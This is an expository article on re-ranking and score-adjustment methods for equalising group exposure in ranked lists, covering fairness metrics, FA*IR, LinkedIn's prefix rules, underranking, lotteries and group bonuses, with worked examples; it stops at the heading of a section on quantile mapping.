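# Re-ranking and Score Adjustment for Group Exposure: Methods, Effects and Cost in Accuracy

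## Rankings, exposure and how group fairness is measured

A ranker scores each candidate or item and lists them from highest to lowest score. Job sites use rankers to show applicants to recruiters, search engines use them to order web pages, and shops, dating services and music platforms use them to decide what a visitor sees first. The score estimates relevance, or how well a candidate or item meets the searcher's need. Sorting by score follows the probability ranking principle, a rule from the 1970s that listing results in decreasing order of probable relevance serves the searcher best.

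That principle covers only the searcher's interests. When a list ranks people, or things people sell to make a living, its order also determines who gets noticed, and small differences in score can give one demographic group much more attention than another. One response is to keep the ranker as it is and correct its output, by changing the scores or reordering the list. The protected group is the group whose representation or attention the operator wants to secure. Whether the correction works depends on what counts as a fair list, and the usual definitions conflict even on a list of six people.

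### Position bias and exposure

People tend to look at and choose items higher in a list regardless of merit, which is called position bias. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005), Cornell students answered ten questions with Google while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They viewed the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first far more. Google's first result might have been better, so in a second phase the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some students and reversed the whole page for others. In the swapped condition, independent judges rated the second result as more relevant in 36 cases. Students clicked only the first result in 10 of these and only the second in 7. The numbers are small, but students still favoured the top result after the swap. Relevance also mattered,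 as the average rank of a clicked result went from 2.66 to 4.03 when the page was reversed.

People can look at results for one reason and choose them for another. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated a closely related experiment with 25 students in Germany in 2016 and found that position still governed where the students looked, while their clicks depended on relevance. Evidence from outside web search is often harder to interpret. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports that, on a platform for one-off work shifts, the chance of a recommendation becoming a favourite fell by about ten percentage points between positions 1 and 16. The platform had not randomised the order, so part of that fall may reflect better recommendations nearer the top.

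Software that chooses on a person's behalf is also influenced by the position of the options. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an AI shopping agent picked the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% of the trials where other cues were weak. Telling the agent to ignore position does not reliably remove the effect, which persisted under such a prompt in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025).

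A high position can also make popular items more popular. In the Music Lab experiment of 2006, visitors chose among 48 unfamiliar songs, and success was more unequal and harder to predict when the site listed songs in order of download count than when it scattered them on a grid. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on populations of language-model agents. In 12 of 13 models, sorting the titles by popularity pulled the agents' recommendations further from their independent judgement than showing the counts without sorting.

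Exposure measures the average attention that a position receives. A common model sets the exposure of position j at 1/log2(1 + j), which gives 1.00, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43, 0.39 and 0.36 for the first six places. This curve comes from accuracy measures, not from observing users. In *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation*, Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019) object that it is too flat. On a list of 100 results, it implies that the last eight together receive more attention than the first, whereas one estimate they cite gives Google's first result about 30% of clicks. They prefer curves whose steepness an auditor can fit to the service, such as a geometric curve, in which each position receives a fixed fraction of the attention of the one above.

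The choice of attention curve can change which group a set of rankings appears to favour. Sapiezynski and colleagues collected 672 result lists from a dating service, where white profiles held the first position disproportionately often and Black profiles were over-represented at the other high ranks. More of the lists looked unfair to Black users than to others under a steep attention curve, but more of them favoured Black users under a flatter one.

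Whatever curve describes attention, it need not match the way relevance declines. In *Equity of Attention*, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) identify this mismatch as the root of the problem. Attention depends on a human perceptual bias and relevance does not, so attention might fall geometrically down a list whose scores fall linearly or hardly at all. Even two candidates of equal merit cannot share a position, so one may receive more attention than the other.

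### Six applicants

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, illustrate the mismatch with a website that shows employers six applicants for a software engineering job. Three are men (group A) and three are women (group B). Relevance is the share of employers who would find the applicant suitable. The paper prints two slightly different sets of relevances, but its reported results fit only the values 0.82 down to 0.77. Sorting by score gives the order AAABBB:

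| Position | Group | Relevance | Exposure | Relevance × exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.82 | 1.000 | 0.820 |
| 2 | A | 0.81 | 0.631 | 0.511 |
| 3 | A | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 4 | B | 0.79 | 0.431 | 0.340 |
| 5 | B | 0.78 | 0.387 | 0.302 |
| 6 | B | 0.77 | 0.356 | 0.274 |

Group A has a mean exposure of about 0.71 and group B about 0.39. Group B receives 45% less exposure although its average relevance is less than 4% lower. The paper's text gives this exposure gap as 30%, which is inconsistent with its formula. With a geometric curve that halves attention at each step, group B would receive an eighth of group A's exposure.

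The last column adds up to about 2.647, which is the list's discounted cumulative gain, or DCG, the standard measure of ranking accuracy. DCG multiplies each item's relevance by the discount for its position and sums the results, so a relevant item counts for more near the top. Singh and Joachims report 3.8193 for the same list because they use natural logarithms. Some versions replace relevance with 2^relevance − 1, which gives extra weight to highly relevant items. Normalised DCG, or NDCG, divides DCG by the highest DCG achievable with the same items, so the sorted list has an NDCG of 1.

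When scores are close together, an intervention can reorder people with little loss in NDCG. Even the worst possible order of these six applicants, lowest score first, has an NDCG of 0.985. The result also depends on whose relevance scores go into the formula. Biega and colleagues, for instance, treat the ranker's own scores as the truth, so a reordering can never show a gain in accuracy, even if those scores were biased against the people it moves up. NDCG also does not measure how groups are treated, and *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) warns that a ranker can have a high NDCG while systematically demoting some candidates.

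### Four goals for one list

A simple definition of a fair list sets a target share for each group and applies it to every prefix, meaning the first k positions for any k. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) requires a group with target share p to have at least p × k members (rounded down) and at most p × k (rounded up) among the first k positions. The target can come from the make-up of a baseline population, a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment. With a target of one half for each group, each successive pair of positions must hold one A and one B, so AAABBB fails at the second position. ABABAB passes, but A has a mean exposure of 0.63 against 0.47 for B because A comes first in every pair.

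Equal exposure requires the same average for both groups, which here is 0.551. No single order of six people achieves it, because the group in first position averages at least 0.581 even if its other two members are last. The closest order is therefore ABBBAA, or the same order with the groups swapped. ABBBAA breaks the prefix rule, since three of its first four places go to B. Only a randomised ranking, which chooses among several orders by lottery, can equalise exposure exactly, with each group's exposure averaged over the possible orders. Singh and Joachims use a linear program to find the most accurate such lottery.

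Equal exposure does not depend on relevance. Singh and Joachims point out that if group B's relevances dropped to 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the goal would still produce the same lottery, and roughly every second applicant shown would be unsuitable. Merit-proportional exposure avoids this by requiring each group's average exposure to be proportional to its average relevance. For the original six applicants, that means average exposures of 0.561 for A and 0.540 for B, which again requires a lottery. With B's relevances at 0.03 to 0.01, however, B's exposure would have to be about one fortieth of A's. No ranking can achieve this, because under the logarithmic curve the bottom three positions get 55% as much exposure as the top three.

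Making exposure proportional to relevance also carries over any errors in the relevance estimates. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) observes that methods of this kind allocate exposure by "worthiness", which they don't define, and use relevance in its place. Singh and Joachims concede in a footnote that the men's three-point lead could come from 3% of employers being biased against women. Proportional exposure would then pass that bias on to the applicants. Biega and colleagues accept that equal attention may be the better goal when there is reason to suspect bias and no way to correct it with confidence.

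Equal opportunity in ranking compares only qualified people. *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems* (Nandy, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2020), a paper from LinkedIn, defines it as requiring that, for every threshold t, a qualified candidate has the same probability of scoring at or below t in each group. Qualified members of every group then have the same distribution of scores, and so of ranks. The condition concerns whole populations of candidates, so a single list can neither establish nor refute it, but the example illustrates a complete violation if all six applicants are qualified, because every B score is at or below 0.79 and every A score is above it. The condition also permits unequal exposure overall if one group has proportionally fewer qualified members. Applying it requires someone to determine who is qualified, and operators often infer this from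 clicks or replies, which themselves depend on where the ranker put the candidate.

### Measures of group fairness

Skew is the easiest measure to read. Geyik and colleagues define it as the natural logarithm of a group's share of the top k divided by its target share, so a negative value means that the group is under-represented. In the ranking AAABBB, group B has a quarter of the first four places against a target of one half, so its skew at k = 4 is ln 0.5, or −0.69. Group A's is ln 1.5, or 0.41. MinSkew is the lowest value across groups and MaxSkew the highest, here −0.69 and 0.41. Skew changes with k. At k = 6 it is zero for both groups. At k = 3 group B has no places, so its skew is undefined and the formula has to be modified.

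NDKL (normalised discounted cumulative Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the group shares in each prefix of the list diverge from their targets. The divergence for a prefix is the sum, over groups, of each group's share multiplied by the logarithm of that share divided by its target. NDKL is the average of these divergences, weighted by the logarithmic discount, and is zero when the shares match the targets at every prefix. With two groups and equal targets, the ranking AAABBB has a divergence of 0.693 at each of the first three prefixes, then 0.131, 0.020 and 0, which gives an NDKL of 0.466. BBBAAA has the same NDKL, so the measure cannot be used to tell which group is losing. A short list cannot reach zero, because the first prefix contains only one person and therefore only one group. For six people in this two-group case, the lowest possible NDKL is 0.221.

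AWRF, or attention-weighted rank fairness, is based on exposure rather than head counts. Sapiezynski and colleagues introduced the idea, and Raj and Ekstrand (2020) named it in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*. AWRF adds up each group's exposure, converts the totals into shares and measures the distance between those shares and a target distribution. In the ranking AAABBB, group A has 64.5% of the exposure against a target of 50%, a gap of 0.145. AWRF also works with several groups and with candidates whose group membership is uncertain.

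The three orders discussed so far compare as follows, with a target of one half throughout:

| Order | Mean exposure of A and B | Meets prefix rule | NDCG | NDKL | Exposure gap (AWRF as a plain difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAABBB | 0.710, 0.391 | No | 1.000 | 0.466 | 0.145 |
| ABABAB | 0.629, 0.473 | Yes | 0.998 | 0.221 | 0.071 |
| ABBBAA | 0.581, 0.521 | No | 0.997 | 0.238 | 0.027 |

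The sorted list scores worst on both measures, but ABABAB scores best on NDKL because it keeps every prefix balanced, while ABBBAA scores best on AWRF because it comes nearer to equal exposure over the whole list. A method that balances prefixes will therefore tend to look better under NDKL. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (2026) re-examines a method that picks each successive item to minimise Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it adds AWRF to the evaluation because NDKL measures nearly the same quantity that the method optimises.

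Readers of published results also need to check whether a higher AWRF means a fairer ranking. The *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (2023), which describes a shared evaluation of search systems, defines AWRF as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, so 1 is the fairest value. The target distribution averages each group's share of the relevant documents with its share of the world population, and the final score is AWRF multiplied by NDCG. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026) applies the same product to current rerankers.

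In this form, AWRF values cluster near the top of the range. With base-2 logarithms, AAABBB scores 0.984 even though it puts every member of one group above every member of the other. In a more extreme case, from a proof in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (2022), a group that makes up a tenth of the population loses all of its exposure in the limit of a long list, and the score approaches about 0.948. A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 can therefore represent a large change in how much exposure each group gets.

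### Exposure and outcomes

Candidates and sellers want exposure because it can lead to a click, a message, an interview or a job, but estimating these outcomes from exposure requires a further assumption. Singh and Joachims use a simple click model in which the probability of a click is the probability that someone examines the item times the probability that the item is relevant. If the exposure values in the example represent examination probabilities, the DCG of 2.647 is also the expected number of clicks, averaging 0.58 per member of group A and 0.31 per member of group B. Singh and Joachims also propose an outcome version of their fairness constraint, which makes each group's expected click rate proportional to its average relevance.

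Real users depart from that model. The students studied by Joachims and colleagues viewed the top two results about equally but clicked the first more often. An employer who reads every profile but prefers one group can undo an even allocation of exposure, and in experiments where people pick from ranked lists, hiring choices do not always match exposure. Order can also distort evaluation. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (2023) models a human screener who tires while working through applications. A candidate's place in the pile then affects whether the screener reaches them and how accurately the screener judges them, even when the order is unrelated to group membership and the scoring is fair.

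*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* treats exposure as the right unit of measurement for an applicant ranker, because recruiters give the top candidates disproportionate attention whether or not they hire them. The operator also controls exposure directly, unlike the employer's decision. But evidence that a method evened out exposure does not show that it changed who got contacted or hired.

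### Where post-processing fits

An operator can intervene at three points. Pre-processing alters the training data. In-processing builds a fairness goal into the ranker's training, usually as a constraint or a penalty added to the quantity that training minimises. Post-processing changes the ranker's output, either the scores or the order.

Nandy and colleagues explain that companies like post-processing because it leaves the existing training pipeline untouched and, since it needs only the final scores, works with virtually any model. Many in-processing methods, by contrast, rely on iterative algorithms that scale poorly to very large datasets. Adjusting scores can also let the operator trade fairness against performance. Nandy and colleagues do this by blending the original and adjusted scores with a weight the operator sets. If retraining changes how the scores are distributed, the operator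 can update the adjustment separately.

Post-processing is convenient, but it has to work with the scores it receives. If the ranker scored individuals within a group inaccurately, moving the whole group up or down leaves those errors in place. Post-processing also generally requires each candidate's group membership, whether known or inferred, at ranking time. In-processing methods can often limit the use of that information to training.

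## Rules for minimum group counts at each point of the list

The simplest post-processing methods set a minimum number of protected candidates for every prefix of the list and move a protected candidate up whenever the ranker's order has too few. The operator chooses a target share, which the method converts into whole numbers of people. A target of half would require one and a half people in the first three places, so each method needs a rule for how far a list may fall below its target. FA\*IR, an algorithm from 2017, allows any shortfall that could plausibly be due to chance, while LinkedIn's methods allow only shortfalls that rounding makes unavoidable.

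### FA\*IR: a test on every prefix

*FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) tests a ranked list against an imaginary fair process that fills the list from the top by tossing a weighted coin. With probability p, the target share, the next place goes to the best remaining protected candidate. Otherwise it goes to the best remaining candidate from the other group. The number of protected candidates in the first k places then follows a binomial distribution. The test computes the probability that this process would put as few protected candidates in the first k places as the real list does, or fewer. The first k places fail if that probability is at or below a significance level, which the paper sets at 0.1.

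With a target of 0.5, the coin leaves the first three places without a protected candidate with probability 0.5³ = 0.125, so a list may open with three people from the other group. For four places the probability is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, so at least one of the first four must be protected. Repeating the calculation gives a table of required counts:

| Target share | First protected candidate due by position | Second | Third | Fourth |
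|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 | 12 | after 12 | after 12 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 9 | 12 | after 12 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

Zehlike and colleagues apply these counts to searches on XING, a German job platform. With a target of 0.4, the results for "copywriter" fail because the first woman appears at position 7. The results for "economist" have a woman first but no other in the top ten, so they fail at position 9. In the results for "market research analyst", men are the minority and hold two of the top ten places. That list passes at 0.4 but fails at 0.5.

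These examples use the uncorrected table, but testing many prefixes gives a fair list many chances to fail. With a target of 0.5, a list built by coin tosses fails somewhere in its first four places 6.3% of the time. This rises to 9.4% by position 7 and 14.6% by position 12, well above the intended 10%. Zehlike and colleagues therefore search for a lower threshold for the individual tests that brings the chance of rejecting a fair list at one or more prefixes back to 10%. To calculate that chance for a given threshold, their algorithm divides the list into blocks that end where the required count rises (4, 3, 2 and 3 places in this example). It carries the probability of each running total from block to block, discards totals below the minimum, and adds up the rest to get the probability of passing.

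For a list of 100 with a target of 0.5, the corrected threshold is 0.0207. The standard correction for 100 independent tests would give about 0.001, which is far too strict because neighbouring prefixes contain mostly the same people. For some short lists with low targets, no threshold produces the intended error rate.

The correction also makes the test more lenient at the top of the list, where position matters most. With a threshold of 0.0207, the first protected candidate must appear by position 6 instead of position 4. Testing 1,000 positions instead of 100 lowers the threshold to 0.0096 and moves this limit to position 7, even though the candidates at the top are the same.

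Once it has the table, FA\*IR sorts the protected candidates and the others into two queues by score and fills the list from the top. If another protected candidate is needed to meet the table's minimum at the current position, the algorithm takes the highest-scoring one left. Otherwise, it takes the higher-scoring of the two candidates at the front of the queues, choosing the protected candidate if they tie. Candidates within each group therefore stay in order of score.

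Zehlike and colleagues measure a person's loss as the gap between their score and the lowest score ranked above them. They prove that, among lists that pass the test and rank each group's members by score, FA\*IR first minimises the largest loss of anyone left off the list, then the largest loss of anyone on it. The proof assumes there are enough protected candidates to fill the required places. If there are too few, the lower part of the list may fail the test.

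The algorithm cannot determine whether a shortfall is unjust. Zehlike and colleagues expect the operator to know that the original order rests on inappropriate grounds and to set the target.

In the example of the six applicants, FA\*IR leaves AAABBB unchanged, so the exposure gap between the groups remains. The first woman is at position 4, where the uncorrected table first requires one, and the list exceeds the later minimums. On a list this short, even complete separation of the groups is too little evidence for the test to reject the ranking.

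### Drawing from a finite pool

Part of that leniency arises because the coin model assumes an unlimited supply of candidates. *hyperFA\*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) replaces the coin with a random draw from the actual pool, in which each person can be drawn only once. If a conference has ten applicants, three of them protected, the first place goes to a protected applicant with probability 3/10. After one protected and one unprotected applicant have been drawn, the probability is 2/8. The number of protected people in the first k places follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes sampling without replacement.

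The two distributions nearly coincide when the list is a small part of a large pool. They diverge once k exceeds about 10% of the pool, or when one group is very small. If only one of ten applicants is protected and the first five places have gone to others, the draw from the pool gives that applicant a one in five chance of the next place, while the coin still gives one in ten. Counts also vary less when drawing without replacement, so a shortfall of a given size is stronger evidence and the test is stricter.

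The difference between FA\*IR and hyperFA\*IR is large here because all six applicants are on the list. Three women and three men can be ordered by gender in 20 ways, and only AAABBB has no woman in the first three places. This order has a probability of 1/20, or 0.05, under a random draw, so hyperFA\*IR rejects it at the 0.1 level, while FA\*IR accepts it. One woman in the first three places is enough to pass, and the re-ranking produces AABABB.

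hyperFA\*IR also corrects for testing many prefixes, but the draws depend on one another in a way that makes FA\*IR's calculation impractical. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues use simulation instead. They shuffle the pool many times, compute the hypergeometric probability at every prefix of each shuffled list and record the lowest. The threshold is the value that 10% of these minimums fall below. A real list receives a score equal to the share of shuffled lists whose minimum is at least as low as its own. Estimating that share to within 0.001, with 90% confidence, takes about 1.5 million shuffles.

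The test was applied to three cohorts at an elite university that had expanded its intake of low-income students, with students ranked by grade point average. In one cohort of 56, students of low socioeconomic status made up 58% but ranked lower than chance would suggest, with a score of 4.1%. The binomial version of the test also rejected this list, though less decisively. A second cohort passed both tests easily.

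The hypergeometric test rejected the third list, with a score of 1.7%, while the binomial test accepted it. Women were over-represented through most of this ranking, and all of them had appeared by about 70% of the way down, leaving only men in the rest. In a finite pool, too many women at the top means too few at the bottom, so a two-sided hypergeometric test of the top also tests the bottom, whereas a binomial test does not.

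A rejection in these cases means only that a random order would rarely look like the actual one. The test does not use the grades, so it cannot distinguish biased grading from a real difference in performance.

A random draw from the pool aims at the pool's own proportions. For affirmative action, Cartier van Dissel and colleagues give each protected candidate a weight ω in the draw:

ω = [ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [(1 − p) / p]

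Here p is the protected group's share of the pool and ρ is the share the operator wants at the first draw. If 30 of 100 candidates are protected and the operator wants 50%, each protected candidate gets 2.33 times the weight of an unprotected one. The probability of drawing a protected candidate starts at 50% and tends to fall towards the pool's proportions as protected candidates leave the pool. With a fixed probability of 50%, all 30 would be placed after about 60 draws, and the last 40 or so places would go to the other group. The weighted draw makes that less likely, but it does not maintain the target share throughout the list, which a legal quota might require.

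### LinkedIn's rounding rules

Geyik and colleagues chose not to use significance tests for LinkedIn's recruiter search, partly because a rule based on plain proportions is easier to explain. A recruiter who knows the gender balance of a talent pool can expect the same balance in the results. The prefix rule they use instead also works with more than two groups.

DetGreedy, the simplest of their algorithms, builds the list one position at a time:

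1. For position k, it multiplies each group's target share by k and rounds the result down for the group's minimum and up for its maximum.
2. If any groups are below their minimum, it takes the highest-scoring next candidate from among those groups.
3. If none are, it takes the highest-scoring next candidate from the groups that are still below their maximum.

For the six applicants, with a target of one half for each group, the first place goes to the man with a score of 0.82. At position 2 each group's minimum rises to one, so the woman with 0.79 comes next, ahead of two men with higher scores. At position 3 both groups have already met their minimum, so the place goes to the applicant with the highest remaining score, the man with 0.81. The final order is ABABAB.

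| Method | Order | Mean exposure of A and B | DCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| FA\*IR | AAABBB | 0.710, 0.391 | 2.647 |
| hyperFA\*IR | AABABB | 0.687, 0.414 | 2.647 |
| DetGreedy | ABABAB | 0.629, 0.473 | 2.643 |

DetGreedy closes about half of the exposure gap at almost no cost in DCG.

DetGreedy considers only the current position, so with four or more groups it can reach a position where it cannot meet every minimum. For example, suppose two large groups have targets of 40% each, two small groups have targets of 10% each, and the best candidates come from the small groups. No minimum applies at the first two positions, so candidates from the small groups fill both. At position 3, the minimum for each large group rises to one (40% of 3 is 1.2), but only one place is available for the two groups.

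Geyik and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with two or three groups. With two, both would have to be below their exact share of the places already filled, which is impossible because together they hold all of those places. With three, the third group would have to be more than one place above its share, which the maximum forbids.

DetCons avoids the dead end in this example. It handles groups below their minimum in the same way, but when there are none, it picks the group whose minimum will rise soonest. Geyik and colleagues illustrate this with targets of 55%, 30% and 15%, where the first nine places hold five, three and one members of the three groups. The first group will need a sixth member by position 11, while the third will not need a second until position 14. DetCons therefore gives position 10 to the first group, even if the third has a stronger candidate. DetRelaxed rounds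 these deadlines up to whole positions and, when several groups share the earliest deadline, picks the highest-scoring candidate among them.

DetCons's conservative rule can rank candidates from small groups lower than their scores warrant. With targets of 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, it fills the first four places from the two large groups, so the best candidate overall could be in fifth place if they belong to a small group.

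Geyik and colleagues prove that a fourth method, DetConstSort, always meets the minimums, but they have no such proof for DetCons and DetRelaxed. DetConstSort inserts a group's next candidate only when that group's minimum rises. It then moves the candidate up past lower scorers as long as this pushes nobody below their latest permitted position.

In simulations with two to ten groups and a million rankings for each number of groups, DetGreedy was the only one of four methods to miss minimum counts, and it missed them more often as the number of groups grew. It also had the highest NDCG. The simulated scores came from the same distribution for every group, so the results give little indication of how much accuracy is lost when groups' scores differ. LinkedIn chose DetGreedy for its live test, where gender was the only attribute. Like every method that counts group members, DetGreedy can fail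 when the group labels are wrong.

### General limits and overlapping groups

FA\*IR and DetGreedy both set limits on group counts and then look for a good list that meets them. *Ranking with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi, 2017) studies the second step when the operator can set any minimum and maximum for each group at each prefix. The algorithm looks for the most valuable list within those limits, as measured by DCG or a similar metric. The difficulty of finding this list depends on how many of the constrained attributes one person can have.

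If each person belongs to exactly one group, an efficient algorithm finds the best list. When the table contains only maximums, a fast greedy method is enough. If people can have three or more attributes at once, such as being a woman, over 50 and disabled, and each attribute has its own limits, even deciding whether any list meets the limits in the table is NP-hard. This means no known algorithm handles every large case efficiently.

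Celis and colleagues give an approximation algorithm for tables of maximums that applies when there are plenty of suitable candidates. If each person has at most three attributes, the algorithm guarantees a ranking with at least a fifth of the best achievable value. The ranking may include up to twice as many people as each maximum allows, so a cap of four in the top ten could let in eight. They expect much better results in practice, because the bad cases depend on high-value candidates with many attributes.

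LinkedIn handles several attributes by treating each combination as its own group, so three genders and three age bands make nine groups. The groups don't overlap and the computation is easy, but the groups become small, and they get very little protection when their minimum counts are rounded down. With nine equal groups, none has a guaranteed place before position 9, and a group with a 5% target has none before position 20. Nine groups is also well into the range where DetGreedy can fail.

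A related problem is merging several rankings of the same candidates into one. *Fairness in Aggregation* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm for finding the best merged top k that satisfies group limits. For a complete merged list, it guarantees a result within a factor of two of the best, improving on the previous factor of three.

### How far individuals fall

Moving some people up a list pushes others down, and an average such as NDCG may not show how far. Zehlike and colleagues tested FA\*IR on data from COMPAS, a US tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, by listing the 1,000 people with the lowest predicted risk. With a target of 50%, the share of African Americans on the list rose from 25% to 46%. NDCG stayed at 0.986, but the person with the largest loss dropped 319 places.

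A large drop in rank need not mean a large difference in merit. In a list of the top 1,500 of 1.6 million SAT takers, with a 60% target for women, the person with the largest loss dropped 365 places. The weakest person placed above them scored 0.017 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores in a pool that large are so close together that a tiny gap covers hundreds of ranks.

*On the Problem of Underranking in Group-Fair Ranking* (Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis, 2020) measures the harm as underranking, the largest ratio of anyone's new rank to their original rank. ABABAB moves the third man from position 3 to position 5, so its underranking is 5/3, or about 1.67.

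They prove that group limits can make some underranking unavoidable. Suppose that the ranker's top n people all belong to one group and the rules cap that group at half of every block of positions. These people need at least 2n positions, so the last of them falls from rank n to 2n or lower. With a cap of 10%, the last falls to 10n or lower. Minimums for the other groups have the same effect if they leave this group the same share of positions.

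The algorithm comes close to this limit by first controlling how far people fall. It spreads the original order over a longer list, leaving gaps at regular intervals, so that nobody falls by more than the chosen factor. It then fills the gaps with people from lower down, favoring groups that are below their minimum. The limits on group counts apply to every run of k consecutive positions instead of every prefix, so the list stays balanced if an employer removes the first few people.

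Gorantla and colleagues compared this algorithm with FA\*IR and with an exact method from Celis and colleagues, using the COMPAS data and a German credit dataset. The exact method generally gave protected groups the same representation as this algorithm but pushed individuals further down the list (more underranking), in one case with almost the same NDCG. FA\*IR had similar underranking to this algorithm but gave protected groups less representation, partly because it is designed to treat a target as met when the count is not significantly below it.

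Underranking is also measured against the original order. If the ranker had placed someone too high because of bias, moving them down is a correction, but it still counts as harm under this measure. Gorantla and colleagues acknowledge that a true order of merit may be debatable or unavailable.

### Drawing lots among permitted lists

Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis later questioned whether a single list can be fair. *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* (2022) points out that one fixed order cannot put every group at the top, and that employers who use the same system would all see the same people first. Merging the groups' queues also means comparing scores across groups, and bias may have distorted those scores.

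One method is a lottery that uses only the order within each group. The operator sets a minimum and maximum for each group in the top k. The lottery picks at random from the permitted combinations of group counts, then from all arrangements of the groups with those counts, and fills each group's places in order of merit. Every list it produces is within the limits, which is a stronger guarantee than meeting them on average. The probability that a given position goes to a given group is between that group's minimum and maximum share, which no fixed order can achieve.

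In the lottery for the six applicants, with three places for each group, each of the 20 patterns is equally likely. Both groups therefore have the same mean exposure over many draws, and the average DCG is 2.635, slightly below DetGreedy's 2.643.

The lottery only partly answers the objection about individuals. Over many searches, it spreads the drops in rank across different people. But a single draw can be harsher than DetGreedy, since one draw in 20 gives BBBAAA and moves the strongest applicant from first place to fourth. Another one in 20 gives AAABBB, because the basic version limits only the top k as a whole. An extension can add limits on prefixes.

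Ignoring how scores compare between groups also reduces accuracy more when those comparisons are reliable. The lottery, like the goal of equal exposure, would treat a group the same even if nearly all its members were unsuitable. It therefore suits an operator who trusts the ranker to compare members within a group but not between groups.

*Maxmin-Fair Ranking* (2021) also draws at random only from lists that satisfy the group limits, but it sets the probabilities so that the worst-off individual does as well as possible.

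## Adjusting scores group by group

An operator can adjust the candidates' scores and then sort as usual, instead of reordering each list. A candidate's new score depends on their old score and group, but not on who else is on the list, so the operator can set the rule in advance and even publish it.

### Bonus points

The simplest rule adds the same bonus to the score of everyone in one group. In the example of the six applicants, the men score 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80 and the women 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77. A bonus for the women changes the order only when it lifts one of them past a man:

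| Bonus for group B | Order | Mean exposure of A and B | DCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | AAABBB | 0.710, 0.391 | 2.647 |
| 0.01 to 0.02 | AABABB | 0.687, 0.414 | 2.647 |
| 0.02 to 0.03 | ABABAB | 0.629, 0.473 | 2.643 |
| 0.03 to 0.04 | BABABA | 0.473, 0.629 | 2.629 |
| 0.04 to 0.05 | BBABAA | 0.414, 0.687 | 2.622 |
| Above 0.05 | BBBAAA | 0.391, 0.710 | 2.619 |

Adding a bonus of 0.005 to the women's scores does not change the ranking. A bonus of 0.029 produces the order ABABAB, where A is a man and B is a woman, and a bonus of 0.031 produces BABABA. That small increase turns an exposure gap of 0.156 in favour of the men into an equal gap in favour of the women. No bonus produces ABBBAA, the order closest to equal exposure, because the bonus would have to be below 0.03 to keep a man in first place and above 0.04 to lift all three women above the second man.

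With thousands of candidates, the steps are much smaller, but the operator still has to find the right bonus. Gale and Marian (2023) calculate it from past data in *Explainable Disparity Compensation for Efficient Fair Ranking*. They measure disparity as a group's share of the selected candidates minus its share of all candidates. If 30% of applicants have low incomes but only 20% of those selected do, the disparity is −0.10. Disparity jumps whenever someone enters or leaves the selection, so standard optimisation methods, which follow a smooth slope, don't work.

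Their algorithm ranks a random sample of candidates with the current bonuses, then raises the bonus of each under-represented group in proportion to its shortfall and lowers the bonus of any over-represented group. It repeats this on new samples with smaller steps and averages the last results to reduce noise. Bonuses never go below zero, because people would see a negative bonus as a penalty. They also add up, so a student with a low income and a disability receives both bonuses.

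Gale and Marian tested the method on records of about 80,000 New York City seventh graders in each of two school years, selecting the top 5% by grades and test results. Using the first year's data, the algorithm set bonuses of 1 point for low-income students, 11.5 for English learners, 12 for students in special education and up to 12 more depending on poverty at the student's school. In the second year, these bonuses cut the combined disparity from 0.37 to 0.034, and the adjusted ranking had an NDCG of 0.957 relative to the original order. Bonuses half as large removed roughly half the disparity. Another set of bonuses, calculated for the whole ranking, reduced the largest gap in average exposure between groups from 0.00899 to 0.00166.

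In one district of 2,500 students, bonuses reduced the disparity from 0.320 to 0.007, while a multi-group version of FA\*IR reduced it to 0.105. The comparison gives the bonuses an advantage because their algorithm minimises the measure used to judge both methods, and because FA\*IR could protect only three non-overlapping subgroups.

Poorly chosen bonuses can overshoot. Paris gave disadvantaged students bonus points that policymakers had set somewhat arbitrarily, and one high school ended up with 83% low-income students against a goal of 40%. A bonus calculated for one cut-off can also be wrong for another. In the New York data, disparity rose again when schools selected a share of students far from the assumed 5%. The algorithm can minimise a weighted average of disparity over many cut-offs, but this gives worse results at any particular cut-off. Bonuses are also a problem when scores are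 coarse. COMPAS has only ten score levels, so a bonus moves large blocks of people at once.

An operator can publish its bonuses, but outsiders can sometimes detect undisclosed ones. Yan, Shetiya and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Rankings with Hidden Group Bonuses*, search for a weighted sum of known attributes, plus a small number of group bonuses, that reproduces an observed ranking exactly. In their example of eight university applicants, one applicant ranks above another who did better on both tests. No positive weighting of the two tests can explain this, but doubling the first test score, adding the second and giving three applicants 5 extra points reproduces the whole order. The search is NP-hard in general, though standard solvers handled a dataset of about 300,000 records with one or two bonus groups. If the search finds no solution, the operator may have treated members of the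 same group differently or used a formula that isn't a weighted sum.

### Quantile mapping

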